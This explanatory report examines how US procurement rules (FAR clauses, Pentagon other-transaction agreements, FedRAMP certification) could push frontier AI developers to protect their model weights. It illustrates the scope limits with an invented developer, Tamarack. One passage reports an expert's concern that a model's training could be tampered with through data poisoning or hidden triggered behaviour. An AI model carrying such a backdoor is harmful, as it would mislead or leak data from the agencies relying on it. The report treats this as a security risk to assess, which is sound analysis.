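# Government Procurement Contracts as a Lever for Frontier AI Lab Security

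## What does it mean to set security rules through government purchasing?

Government procurement is the purchase of goods and services by public agencies. In the United States, federal agencies buy artificial intelligence from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Like any buyer, a government can refuse to pay for a product that doesn't meet its terms, and those terms can include how well the seller protects its own computers. Agencies already set such terms for other suppliers. A 2016 rule from DoD, GSA and NASA, *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Basic Safeguarding of Contractor Information Systems*, added a standard clause requiring contractors to apply basic safeguards to systems that process, store or transmit information from a federal contract.

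That clause protects information connected with the government's business. A trained AI model is usually the developer's property, and the developer keeps copies of it in places unrelated to any government contract.

### Model weights as a target

An AI model of this kind has an architecture, which determines how the calculation runs, and weights, the numbers learned in training. Once training ends, the weights are in effect a very large file, and anyone who copies it and has suitable hardware can run the model.

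The research organization RAND (2024) reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At that rate, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens before spending what GPT-4 cost to train. These figures are for 2023 models and prices have changed since, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running one is the reason to steal it. Besides the weights, the thief needs the architecture, which RAND considers harder to keep secret and which an attacker might infer from the weights. The developer can't monitor a stolen copy or restrict its use.

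For a state, the time saved may matter as much as the money. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) covers a July 2026 hearing of the House Intelligence Committee, where former officials argued that China would use a range of intelligence methods to take AI technology from American companies. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that China's Ministry of State Security would today be "looking at frontier model companies". This testimony was about motive and did not document a theft of weights. Two years earlier, RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about leaked models from Meta and Mistral.

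Chinese companies can learn from American models more cheaply through distillation, which doesn't require the weights. A company sends a model large numbers of requests and trains its own model on the answers. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six firms of extracting billions of tokens this way. Distillation produces an imitation of the model's abilities, whereas stealing the weights yields the model itself. But even a developer that secures its weights perfectly can lose ground to distillation carried out through ordinary customer accounts.

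Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a developer can isolate its weights as discrete digital artifacts, while its research techniques exist in code, documents, conversations and the memories of its staff. Weights are therefore easier to cover in a contract, since a buyer can ask where each copy is and who can read it. RAND put frontier models in the terabytes, and their size makes copying easier to notice. But a commercial model has to be online at nearly all hours, which limits how far its owner can isolate it. RAND grades the protection of weights on five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the most capable states.

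### One developer, three systems

An invented developer, Tamarack, will make the rules easier to follow. Tamarack has trained one frontier model and keeps its weights on three systems:

- **The training cluster** holds the original weights. Tamarack's researchers work on it every day and use it to build the next model.
- **The commercial service** holds a copy and answers requests from paying customers over the internet.
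- **The government enclave** holds another copy, on separate servers that only government users can reach.

A spy who wants the model needs only one copy and will presumably go after the one that is easiest to steal. If the training cluster is easier to enter than the enclave, heavy protection of the enclave does little to prevent the model's theft. It may still do a great deal to protect the government's documents and questions, which pass through the enclave and never reach the cluster.

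A government security assessment covers only the systems inside a line called the authorization boundary, because an assessor cannot inspect every computer that a company owns. Before an agency runs Tamarack's model on its network, an official must accept the risk on the basis of such an assessment. If the boundary encloses only the enclave, the assessor may test the enclave's servers, its administrators' accounts and its connections to other systems. The training cluster, where the enclave's copy of the weights came from, lies outside the boundary. An authorization for the enclave is then sound evidence about that copy but provides none about the other two.

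### A command and a condition of sale

A government that wants Tamarack to guard its weights can require this by law or make it a condition of a purchasing contract. A statute, or a regulation under one, binds every developer it covers, including those that sell nothing to the government. A contract condition binds only developers that agree to it. If Tamarack finds the terms too expensive, it can decline the contract and leave its training cluster unchanged.

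This limit is central to the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman's critique of what she calls regulation by contract in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). She writes that agreements between the government and individual vendors "bind only the parties who signed them" and lack the public deliberation and durability of a statute. Tillipman was writing about limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the vendor wanted to impose on the government. Security terms would instead let the government restrict the vendor, but they too would bind only the parties who signed.

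The practical advantages of contract conditions are that officials can write a term for a particular model, revise it when the contract comes up for renewal, and cover the cost of compliance through the price. However, the conditions bind only developers that sell to the government. A developer with a very capable model and no federal customers is not covered, however much a foreign intelligence service might want its weights. Even when a developer is willing to sell, its incentive to comply depends on how much the contract is worth to it compared with the cost of the security.

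### What "without new legislation" means

Agencies can set such conditions without a new act of Congress, because existing statutes authorize them to buy and require them to protect information. The purchasing statutes let them make contracts and, within limits, choose the terms. The information-security statutes cover the government's own systems and those that private companies run for it. Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* reproduces the statutory definition of a federal information system, which is one "used or operated by an executive agency, by a contractor", or by another organization on an agency's behalf. Part 40 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten security chapter of the federal purchasing rules, has a similar definition for national security systems, which include those that handle classified information or are critical to military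 and intelligence missions.

These definitions cover the enclave that Tamarack runs for agencies but, on their face, not the training cluster it runs for itself. It is less clear whether they cover the commercial service. FedRAMP, the government-wide program that assesses cloud services, may apply if federal employees want to use that service for government work.

The executive branch can also change the standard clauses on its own authority. It is now rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the council in charge of the FAR issued four proposed rules on June 23, 2026 that would replace interim text in twenty parts of the FAR with permanent regulations. Contracting officers do not have to wait for those rules to become final. In a July 2026 memo, the Department of Defense (2026) told them to use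 the revised part 40 instead of the codified version. A later administration could weaken a security clause in the same way, so these rules are easier to undo than a statute.

Congress has already directed the Pentagon, in section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act, to develop security requirements for the AI it buys. "Without new legislation" therefore means without any statute beyond those in force in December 2026, and in particular without a law requiring all developers to protect their weights.

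### Four routes to a model

The security terms that apply to Tamarack depend first on how an agency obtains the model. Tillipman describes the main purchasing methods in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology).

The most common arrangement is a contract for a commercial product under part 12 of the FAR. A contracting officer and Tamarack sign it, largely on the terms Tamarack offers its other customers. Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul* requires agencies to buy commercial products where these meet their needs. They must accept commercial software under the license customarily offered to the public, to the extent that the license is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. Other parts of the FAR still apply except where they conflict with part 12, so some security rules apply by default. Part 40 bars agencies from dealing with contractors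 that supply or use certain products, including software from the Russian company Kaspersky and telecommunications equipment from Huawei. It also now contains the basic safeguarding rule of 2016. Neither measure is about model weights. An agency that wanted the training cluster protected would have to request it, and part 12 limits what the agency can demand beyond customary commercial terms.

The commercial purchase has two common variations. An agency may add an AI feature, such as Microsoft Copilot, to a software license it already holds, and the terms of the old license then normally apply. Or it may order from a schedule of contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, has negotiated in advance. The ordering agency then has little authority to change the terms. A good security clause in the GSA's master agreement would therefore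 cover many buyers at once, but if the clause were missing, any single buyer would find it hard to add.

A negotiated contract under FAR part 15 has the same two signatories but gives the agency more freedom to set terms. The FAR's default security clauses still apply, and the agency can add requirements to its request for proposals, which each bidder must then meet and price. Tillipman considers this the route with the most freedom to tailor terms, but notes that agencies often avoid it for AI because it is slow. The two kinds of FAR contract also overlap. For commercial purchases above $9 million, agencies generally combine part 12 with procedures from part 15 or from the rules on sealed bids, and the preference for customary commercial terms remains.

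The third route is the other transaction agreement, or OT, a negotiated agreement that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. The Department of Defense's proposed rule *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2024) explains that an OT is legally binding but is not a procurement contract. Most statutes and regulations written for procurement contracts, including the FAR, therefore do not apply to it. Laws that do not depend on the type of agreement, such as those on public spending, still apply. An agreements officer signs for the government, and Tamarack signs directly.

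Most security terms in an OT are negotiated, with some exceptions. Under the Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023), officials must apply the national rules for industrial security when an agreement involves classified information. When it involves controlled unclassified information, which is unclassified government information that rules require to be protected, they should ensure that the company's own systems meet a federal standard called NIST SP 800-171. Certain statutory bans on foreign products also apply. Because the two information rules apply only to systems that handle the government's information, they give the Pentagon no reason to examine Tamarack's training cluster if it never receives any. Protection for the original weights would then have to come from a negotiated term.

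The Pentagon used OTs for frontier AI in 2025, when it made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions* records that in March of that year the Secretary of Defense had also made OTs a default form of award under the Pentagon's main process for acquiring software. That choice is in some tension with strict security terms. The *Contracting Cone* from DAU, the Pentagon's training body, presents OTs as a way to remove barriers that keep commercial companies from doing business with the government, and an expensive demand to rebuild a training cluster would be a new barrier. But because OTs free officers from standard clauses, they also let officers ask for terms that no standard clause contains.

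In the last route, the agency buys the model through another company, which has its own commercial agreement with the developer. Anthropic's model Claude reached classified networks partly this way, inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. The arrangement is the same if a cloud company sells access to Tamarack's model under its own government contract. A security clause in the agency's contract binds the company that signed it, and reaches Tamarack only through a flow-down, a term that the prime contractor must pass on to its subcontractors.

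Whether clauses flow down to subcontractors depends on the type of prime contract. For FAR contracts, the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* notes that the rules proposed in June 2026 come with tables of the clauses that contractors would have to pass on to commercial subcontractors. For OTs, the Pentagon's guide leaves most flow-downs to negotiation, but everyone who receives controlled or restricted information must be bound by the rules for handling it. Tamarack might receive no such information. It could give a copy of its weights to the cloud company, which would run the enclave under strict federal terms, while the agency had no contract with Tamarack, which would still hold the original weights.

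## What did the 2025 defense AI contracts require?

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which brings AI into the armed forces, made separate agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. All four were other transaction agreements (OTs) for prototypes, so any protection for the companies' training clusters had to come from negotiated terms. The government has since released part of the paperwork because of a lawsuit. Published accounts of it contain much about the companies' work but little about how they must protect their models.

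### Ceilings and commitments

The Pentagon announced the OpenAI agreement in June 2025. HigherGov, a database of government awards, reproduces the notice, which gives the agreement a value of $200 million and records that the Pentagon was obligating $1,999,998 at signing. To obligate money is to commit it legally. The $200 million was a ceiling, and the government had no duty to spend up to it. Three more awards followed on July 14, and the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) gives the same two figures for each. (Many official documents have used the name Department of War for the Pentagon since late 2025.)

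| Developer | Company that signed | Ceiling | Committed at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| xAI (presumably) | AIQ Phase LLC | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |

xAI's name does not appear in the July 14 notice. CDAO (2025) named all four developers that day, however, and the other three awards have obvious recipients, so the agreement with AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco is presumably xAI's. In total the Pentagon committed just under $8 million against ceilings of $800 million, or one percent.

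HigherGov's record of OpenAI's agreement, last modified on March 31, 2026, lists an end date of June 2027 instead of June 2026 and a total obligation of $1,999,999, one dollar more than at signing. By the time of that update, OpenAI had agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks. The record may be out of date, or the Pentagon may pay for the classified work in some other way, so it does not show what OpenAI has earned. Poulson points out in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that USASpending.gov, the government's public site on federal spending, does not list OTs, which makes later payments hard to follow. Poulson also found that a $3.5 million contract for AI training at US Cyber Command was worth about 75 percent more to OpenAI than the money committed under the "$200 million" agreement.

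For a frontier developer, $2 million is a very small sum. Poulson cites a *Financial Times* report that put Anthropic's projected annual revenue at $19 billion in March 2026. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $2 million in about an hour. A developer is unlikely to rebuild a training cluster for that sum, although it might do more for the other $198 million or for a place in later and larger military programs. The award amounts were fixed, so a company that spent more on security than planned could not simply bill the government for the difference.

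The Pentagon's notices and Anthropic's announcement both describe the awards as prototype OTs. They are better authority than an early DefenseScoop report, *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, which called the awards indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts. Under such contracts, an agency places orders as needs arise. They normally come under the FAR and would have carried default clauses such as the basic safeguarding rule of 2016.

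### What the companies agreed to do

CDAO wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning sequences of tasks that a model carries out with limited supervision. Anthropic announced that it would build working prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning models trained further on the Pentagon's own material. OpenAI's suggested uses included analyzing acquisition data and supporting cyber defense, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. Google's offer included its AI chips and air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* noted that those systems were already authorized for Secret and Top Secret work.

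The announcements did not include the contract terms. The news site The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which has put the records online. The records run to more than 400 pages and include the original agreements with all four companies and later amendments. The government blacked out large parts. The main account of their contents is The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, from September 2026.

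All four agreements have a two-way "information sharing" provision. The Pentagon may give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on operational missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies provide access to their best language models and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. They also brief officials on how their models perform, how other customers use them or might soon use them, and where the technology is heading. Google agreed to do additional teaching, including seminars on "responsible AI" and classified and unclassified briefings on how US adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy staff from each company were to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

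The material the Pentagon hands over is the part of this exchange that matters most for the companies' security. The rules for classified and controlled information apply even under an OT, so if Tamarack accepted a classified or controlled briefing paper, the Pentagon would have grounds to ask how Tamarack protects the computers that hold it. Tamarack could satisfy those rules by keeping the Pentagon's papers on a few separate machines, without changing anything on its training cluster.

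Test datasets and fine-tuning data are harder to keep apart in this way, because a developer has to bring them together with a model. If Tamarack's researchers ran a controlled Pentagon dataset on the training cluster, the cluster would be handling government information, and the rules for that information would arguably apply to it. Fine-tuning adds another problem, since the finished weights may retain some of the data. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned in DefenseScoop that outsiders can sometimes extract such data by observing a model's answers. A careful developer would avoid the problem by fine-tuning a copy inside the government enclave, so that the rules would again not apply to the original weights. The Intercept's account does not cover where the companies do this work.

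The companies also agreed to supply "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict the dangers that their own future products might pose. According to the contracts, these exercises were meant to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". A developer could use such a session to discuss the theft of its weights, but the language The Intercept quotes is about the risks of upcoming models and features. Khlaaf objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and she argued for independent assessment. Her objection also applies to security, since a briefing by Tamarack on its own defenses would be weaker evidence than an inspection.

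Later versions of the agreements added deliverables as the work went on, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

### Vetting before the awards

DefenseScoop asked CDAO what it had done before making the awards to establish that it could trust the models in military use. A defense official answered by email that the Pentagon would assess "both the opportunities and risks" as part of the prototyping work, and that all deployments would comply with applicable security policies. The official gave no example of a check made before the awards and declined to answer follow-up questions. The official also spoke of safeguarding "our people, our data, and our mission" but did not mention the computers on which the companies keep their models.

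Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the official should simply have said that CDAO would work closely with each company on testing. Khlaaf was more critical, arguing that proper testing takes much longer than the Pentagon took to make these awards. She accepted that some research and experimental contracts might not need such testing, but thought it necessary here because the Pentagon had announced that the models would address critical national security problems.

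Khlaaf wanted an independent assessor to confirm that nobody had tampered with any part of the pipeline that produces a model, for example by poisoning the training data or planting hidden behavior that appears only in particular circumstances. A model can be free of tampering and still be easy to steal, but assessing the two risks would involve some of the same checks. Anyone who checked Tamarack's pipeline for tampering would have to examine who can enter the training cluster and change files there, and many of those people could presumably copy the weights too.

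Of the four companies, only Anthropic answered DefenseScoop's questions. It cited its safety testing and its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, but gave no details of any tests with the Pentagon. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) publicized a letter about the xAI award. Warren was concerned about false and antisemitic output from xAI's chatbot, Grok, and about xAI's access to sensitive government data.

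### The February 2026 amendment

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their agreement to let the military use OpenAI's models on classified networks. Anthropic had refused a similar deal in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI was already supplying a custom version of ChatGPT for unclassified work on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. ExecutiveGov reported that the platform passed a million users in its first two months. Google and xAI soon reached classified-network agreements too. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a new set of contracts covered Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's categories for systems that hold classified information.

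Under the released version of OpenAI's amendment, the company places its engineers inside the military to help government staff set up and use the system. They may work at combatant commands, which run operations in a region or field, and in other "warfighting support settings". The government blacked out the entire section headed "System Oversight", so it could concern human supervision of the model, OpenAI's monitoring of how the military uses it, or the security of the system.

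OpenAI published its own description, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a day after signing. It says that the military reaches the models only through a cloud service, that OpenAI runs the "safety stack" (the software that screens requests and answers), and that engineers and researchers with security clearances stay involved. The clauses it quotes allow all lawful uses, with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but none concerns how OpenAI guards its weights. That omission is not very informative, because OpenAI was answering public criticism about surveillance and weapons and had no particular reason to discuss its defenses against spies.

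One of the terms probably does help protect the weights. OpenAI does not put its models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as drones or vehicles. It says this is to prevent autonomous weapons, but keeping the models in data centers also stops an enemy from obtaining them by capturing equipment.

OpenAI and the Pentagon changed the terms again within three days. By March 2 they had added language against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. The earlier text had covered only "private information", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The additions have nothing to do with the security of weights, but they show how quickly the parties to an OT can write a new term when both want one.

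### The disputed draft

One version of the OpenAI agreement in the records, labeled P00003, lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" as a deliverable. It defines these as models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A model's refusal is a response that turns down a request, usually for safety reasons. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes the later dispute over whether OpenAI had agreed to this.

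OpenAI's spokesperson said that it had not. The company said the document was an early draft from the Pentagon, which removed the phrase after OpenAI objected. The Intercept had requested only final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate page, signed by both sides and dated February 6, 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to a version labeled P00003.

A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then told The Intercept some hours later to disregard the confirmation. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested it might be a draft but was not sure. Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson then said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether it appeared in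 an earlier one.

OpenAI's account is plausible. It fits the company's February 28 public statement that it was not supplying models with their "guardrails off", and the Justice Department eventually agreed with OpenAI's account. Only the executed P00003 could settle the matter, and the government had not produced it as of September 2026. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted the text.

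The disputed phrase is about model behavior, but the episode also affects what the documents can show about security requirements. If officials released one draft as a signed contract, other documents in the collection may be drafts too. A security clause in a draft might not be in force, and the signed version might include clauses the draft lacks.

### Security terms in the records

The two articles in The Intercept are mainly about military uses of AI and contain only scattered information on security, the clearest of which is about data. The information-sharing provision lists what the companies may receive from the Pentagon, but The Intercept does not describe any rules for storing it. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it would work with its commercial cloud partners to meet the Pentagon's strictest requirements for handling information, from controlled unclassified information upward.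 Those requirements would apply to the cloud systems through which military users reach Claude, which correspond to Tamarack's government enclave.

At least some of the staff who work with the military also appear to need security clearances. Google could not give classified briefings without cleared staff, and OpenAI has said publicly that the engineers it sends to the military hold clearances. The government investigates people before clearing them, which would help against a spy among those engineers, but not against one among the many more researchers who work on the original weights and never deal with the Pentagon.

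Only Anthropic made a direct statement about the weights themselves. Shanahan had wanted to know whether the companies gave their raw weights to the government, which he said would be "a big deal" because the government could then do much more than it can with ordinary access. Anthropic replied, "We do not share our model weights." Even so, not every copy appears to stay on Anthropic's own machines, because the company says its Claude Gov models for national security customers run on Amazon Web Services infrastructure, and a model can only run where there is a copy of its weights. Anthropic's reply also did not cover how it protects the copies it keeps for itself.

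Neither article mentions a duty to report cyber incidents, a restriction on foreign ownership or a standard for protecting weights, but the agreements may still have such terms. Contracts often include security requirements by citing a policy or attaching an appendix, which a reporter looking for evidence about weapons and surveillance could easily pass over. The Intercept does report that the documents it received on Google and xAI have no "System Oversight" section. But OpenAI's oversight section appeared in the amendment that covered classified networks, and the government had not yet released Google's and xAI's agreements for such networks.

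Redactions could be hiding security terms in at least three places: the deliverables that the parties added later, the "System Oversight" section and the text on Mission Models. The government has an obvious reason to withhold details of a company's defenses, since publishing them would help an attacker, and the company could object to their release as commercially confidential. The public might therefore be unable to tell whether a contract has a strict clause on model weights or none at all.

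Even a strict security clause might not cover the training cluster if a subsidiary signed the contract. A subsidiary's promise to protect "its" systems may not extend to the parent's computers, where the training takes place. Google's agreement is with Google Public Sector, its subsidiary that sells to government (Kelly, 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*). OpenAI also signed through a public-sector company, while Anthropic signed as Anthropic PBC, its main corporate entity. The Pentagon could extend the protection to the parent's systems by naming the parent and its affiliates in the agreement, or by having the parent sign as well.

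## What does FedRAMP authorization check, and what does it leave out?

FedRAMP publishes its rules and applies the same ones to every cloud provider. The Pentagon, by contrast, negotiated its 2025 agreements with one developer at a time, and much of their text is still secret. FedRAMP began as White House guidance, and Congress later put it into statute. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, explains that agencies depend on it because a shared baseline saves each of them from repeating a technical review that few could carry out alone.

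FedRAMP reissued its rules in June 2026 and changed much of its vocabulary. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a "FedRAMP authorization" is now called a "certification", to distinguish it from the authorization to operate (ATO) that an agency grants. The old Low, Moderate and High levels are now Classes B, C and D, and a new Class A is for providers that plan to reach a higher class later. Companies still tend to use the old terms.

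### The steps to a certification

If Tamarack wants agencies to use the model in its government enclave, it first chooses a level. The levels come from a federal standard that ranks information by the harm that would follow if someone disclosed, altered or blocked access to it: limited for Low, serious for Moderate, and severe or catastrophic for High. Under the 2026 rules, each agency ranks its own system this way, and the provider's class describes how much assurance the provider offers. The model's value affects neither, so Tamarack could use a Class B service to run a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, as long as agencies used it only for low-risk information.

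Each class has a baseline, which is a minimum list of safeguards, or controls, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalog SP 800-53. The controls range from managing user accounts to screening staff. The certification rules from FedRAMP (2026) list 155 controls for Class B, 322 for Class C and 409 for Class D, counting the numbered enhancements that extend a basic control. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* gives 156, 323 and 410 for the earlier baselines, which had one more control each because they included CA-05, a requirement to plan a fix for each known weakness. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that a list of accepted weaknesses has replaced these plans because providers mostly used them to leave weaknesses unfixed for long periods.

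Many controls leave a value unspecified, such as the number of failed logins that locks an account. FedRAMP used to set many of these values, but now it lets providers set most of them and encourages providers to compete on quality. Two services in the same class can therefore differ in strictness.

Tamarack next decides which of its systems belong to the service and hires an independent assessor that FedRAMP recognizes. All three baselines include penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. Classes C and D add red-team exercises, which imitate a real attacker more fully. The assessor must finish no more than three months before Tamarack applies, but can update an assessment that is three to nine months old by reviewing what has changed. Tamarack must also check its own paperwork within the seven days before it applies.

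The decision then follows one of two paths. On the agency path, an agency sponsors the service and signs its own ATO, and FedRAMP reviews the result. On the program path, FedRAMP certifies the service directly, without a sponsor. Either way, each agency that wants to use the service must decide for itself whether to accept the risk. FedRAMP changed its terms partly because too many people believed its approval settled this question for the whole government.

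A certified provider has to keep looking for vulnerabilities, report regularly to its agency customers and repeat the independent assessment every year. It must also report security incidents, but FedRAMP (2026) defines these as only those that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Tamarack would probably have to report a spy who copied the weights from its enclave, because the spy would have been so close to the government's data. Under this definition, it would have no duty to tell FedRAMP about the same theft from its training cluster.

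### The 20x path and the priority for AI

The process described so far is largely Rev5, the older type of certification, which relies mainly on documented plans. FedRAMP announced a replacement, 20x, in March 2025. Under 20x, a provider shows that it meets a set of "key security indicators", short statements of a result, such as that each user can reach only the resources they need. For Class C, the provider must check every indicator continually by at least two automated methods and keep six months of results. Class D requires four methods and eighteen months of results.

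Automated checks could catch a badly configured server within hours, whereas an annual review might miss it for most of a year. They work less well for questions of judgment, such as whether a researcher needs access to a file. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that 20x was no longer a pilot and that Class B and C applications would open on August 31, 2026. A pilot for Class D was still to come. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 applications after June 11, 2027, and existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028.

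AI companies got early access to this path. From August 18, 2025, FedRAMP gave priority to conversational AI services intended for routine use by federal workers (FedRAMP, 2025). To qualify, a company had to show demand from at least five large agencies or have a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. It also needed a place on GSA's schedule of pre-negotiated contracts, business features such as single sign-on, and the ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months. FedRAMP gave qualifying companies extra help before and after they applied, and accepted their applications outside the normal window. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list.

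One criterion that does concern models required the company to guarantee that "any model information from training on customer data" would stay in the customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise. If an agency had Tamarack fine-tune a model on agency records, the guarantee would restrict where the resulting weights could go but would not affect the original weights.

The program was speeding up in general. FedScoop reported 114 authorizations in fiscal year 2025 by July, against 49 in all of fiscal 2024.

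### Which developers are certified

In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and for its API, which lets other software send requests to its models. FedRAMP's marketplace entry dates the certification to January 9, 2026, and lists it as Class C on the program path, so OpenAI needed no agency sponsor. The entry also lists one agency authorization.

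Anthropic's Claude for Government runs at the FedRAMP High level, but according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government*, the authorization "is held through" Palantir's federal cloud service. Agencies can also use Claude through Amazon's and Google's government clouds, both at High. Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's ordinary business product, has no FedRAMP authorization. As for the models themselves, Anthropic says that "AI models are software components, not cloud services", and that customers rely on the status of the platform that hosts them.

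Google is both a developer and a cloud provider, so it can offer its Gemini models from a platform that already has High authorization. This is an advantage because the authorization process is expensive, especially for newcomers, according to FedScoop in 2025. FedScoop also reported that large cloud companies had brought AI tools to agencies through services that were already authorized. xAI had no such platform, and FedScoop reported in April 2026 that the company was seeking High authorization with the Department of Agriculture as its sponsor.

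| Developer | Service | Level | Holder of the authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Government versions of ChatGPT Enterprise and the API | Moderate (Class C) | OpenAI, through 20x |
| Anthropic | Claude for Government | High (Class D) | Palantir's federal cloud |
| Anthropic | Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI | High (Class D) | Amazon and Google |
| Google | Google's Vertex AI platform, in its government configuration | High (Class D) | Google |
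| xAI | Grok | Seeking High in April 2026 | None at that time |

A higher level in the table does not mean a developer protects its original weights better. Anthropic's High status is based on the clouds that host Claude, while OpenAI had to provide evidence about systems it runs itself to get its Moderate status. OpenAI's certification may therefore have involved more scrutiny of the developer, despite the lower level.

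### The one-dollar deals

In August 2025 GSA began signing agreements that gave agencies AI services for almost nothing, under a purchasing program called OneGov. OpenAI charged each agency $1 a year, and xAI charged $0.42 for eighteen months. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) lists Meta, Anthropic and Google among the other companies with agreements.

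GSA did not require FedRAMP status for all of these offers. GSA (2025) described the xAI agreement as giving agencies an "upgrade path" to FedRAMP-aligned subscriptions, which implies that the basic offer did not include them. Carahsoft, which resells Claude to agencies, offers either the FedRAMP High product or the commercial one for $1 on its *OneGov Initiative* page. According to Anthropic's help page, the low price applies only to the High product, so the commercial option may have been temporary. In September 2026 GSA announced a deal with OpenAI for a 50 percent discount on usage, with no minimum order. The deal covers models "including those in FedRAMP-authorized environments", so it presumably covers some outside them too.

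GSA's general purchasing guidance is stricter on paper. It requires cloud providers to have FedRAMP authorization or be "in the process of obtaining" it, but a company can remain in that process for a long time.

The security features that the companies and GSA advertised with these deals concern the agencies' data. The full agreements could contain more, but the $1 price covered none of the cost of extra security. The companies evidently wanted federal workers to get used to their products, so GSA could have asked for security commitments in exchange for access to those workers. But a company losing money on the sale could easily have refused.

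### Drawing the boundary around Tamarack

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) mainly determines how much of Tamarack an assessor would examine. It requires a provider to include everything "likely to handle federal customer data" or likely to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Federal customer data means what agencies and their users supply, such as documents and questions. The provider first decides what falls within the scope, and the assessor and FedRAMP review that decision.

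**The government enclave** is inside the boundary, because it receives the agencies' questions and the model's weights process them there.

**The commercial service** could be inside or outside the boundary. If Tamarack asked FedRAMP to certify the service that all its customers use, the assessor would examine that service, including its copy of the weights. If Tamarack offered agencies only the enclave, the commercial service would be outside the boundary, except for any parts it shares with the enclave. For example, a shared login system for administrators should be inside the boundary, because it could let an intruder cross from the commercial service into the enclave.

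**The training cluster** never receives the agencies' questions, so Tamarack would have to include it only if it were likely to affect them. It arguably is, because someone who tampered with the model during training could make it give agencies false answers or, if it can operate other software, send their documents elsewhere. But FedRAMP defines "likely" as a reasonable degree of probability in context, and Tamarack could reply that it tests each finished model before moving it into the enclave. If the assessor accepted this, they would check that the right file arrived unaltered and would have no reason to ask who else had copied it. If not, they would examine the cluster, but for signs of tampering rather than theft. The risk of theft alone would not bring the cluster inside the boundary, because stealing the model has no effect on federal data.

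The boundary covers less of Tamarack when a cloud provider runs the enclave, because the provider applies for the certification and Tamarack is one of its suppliers. The provider has to document outside resources that could affect federal data and explain how it limits the risk. FedRAMP also excludes software delivered for installation on an agency's own machines, so if Tamarack gave an agency the weights to run itself, FedRAMP would not cover that copy. The agency would still need an ATO for its system.

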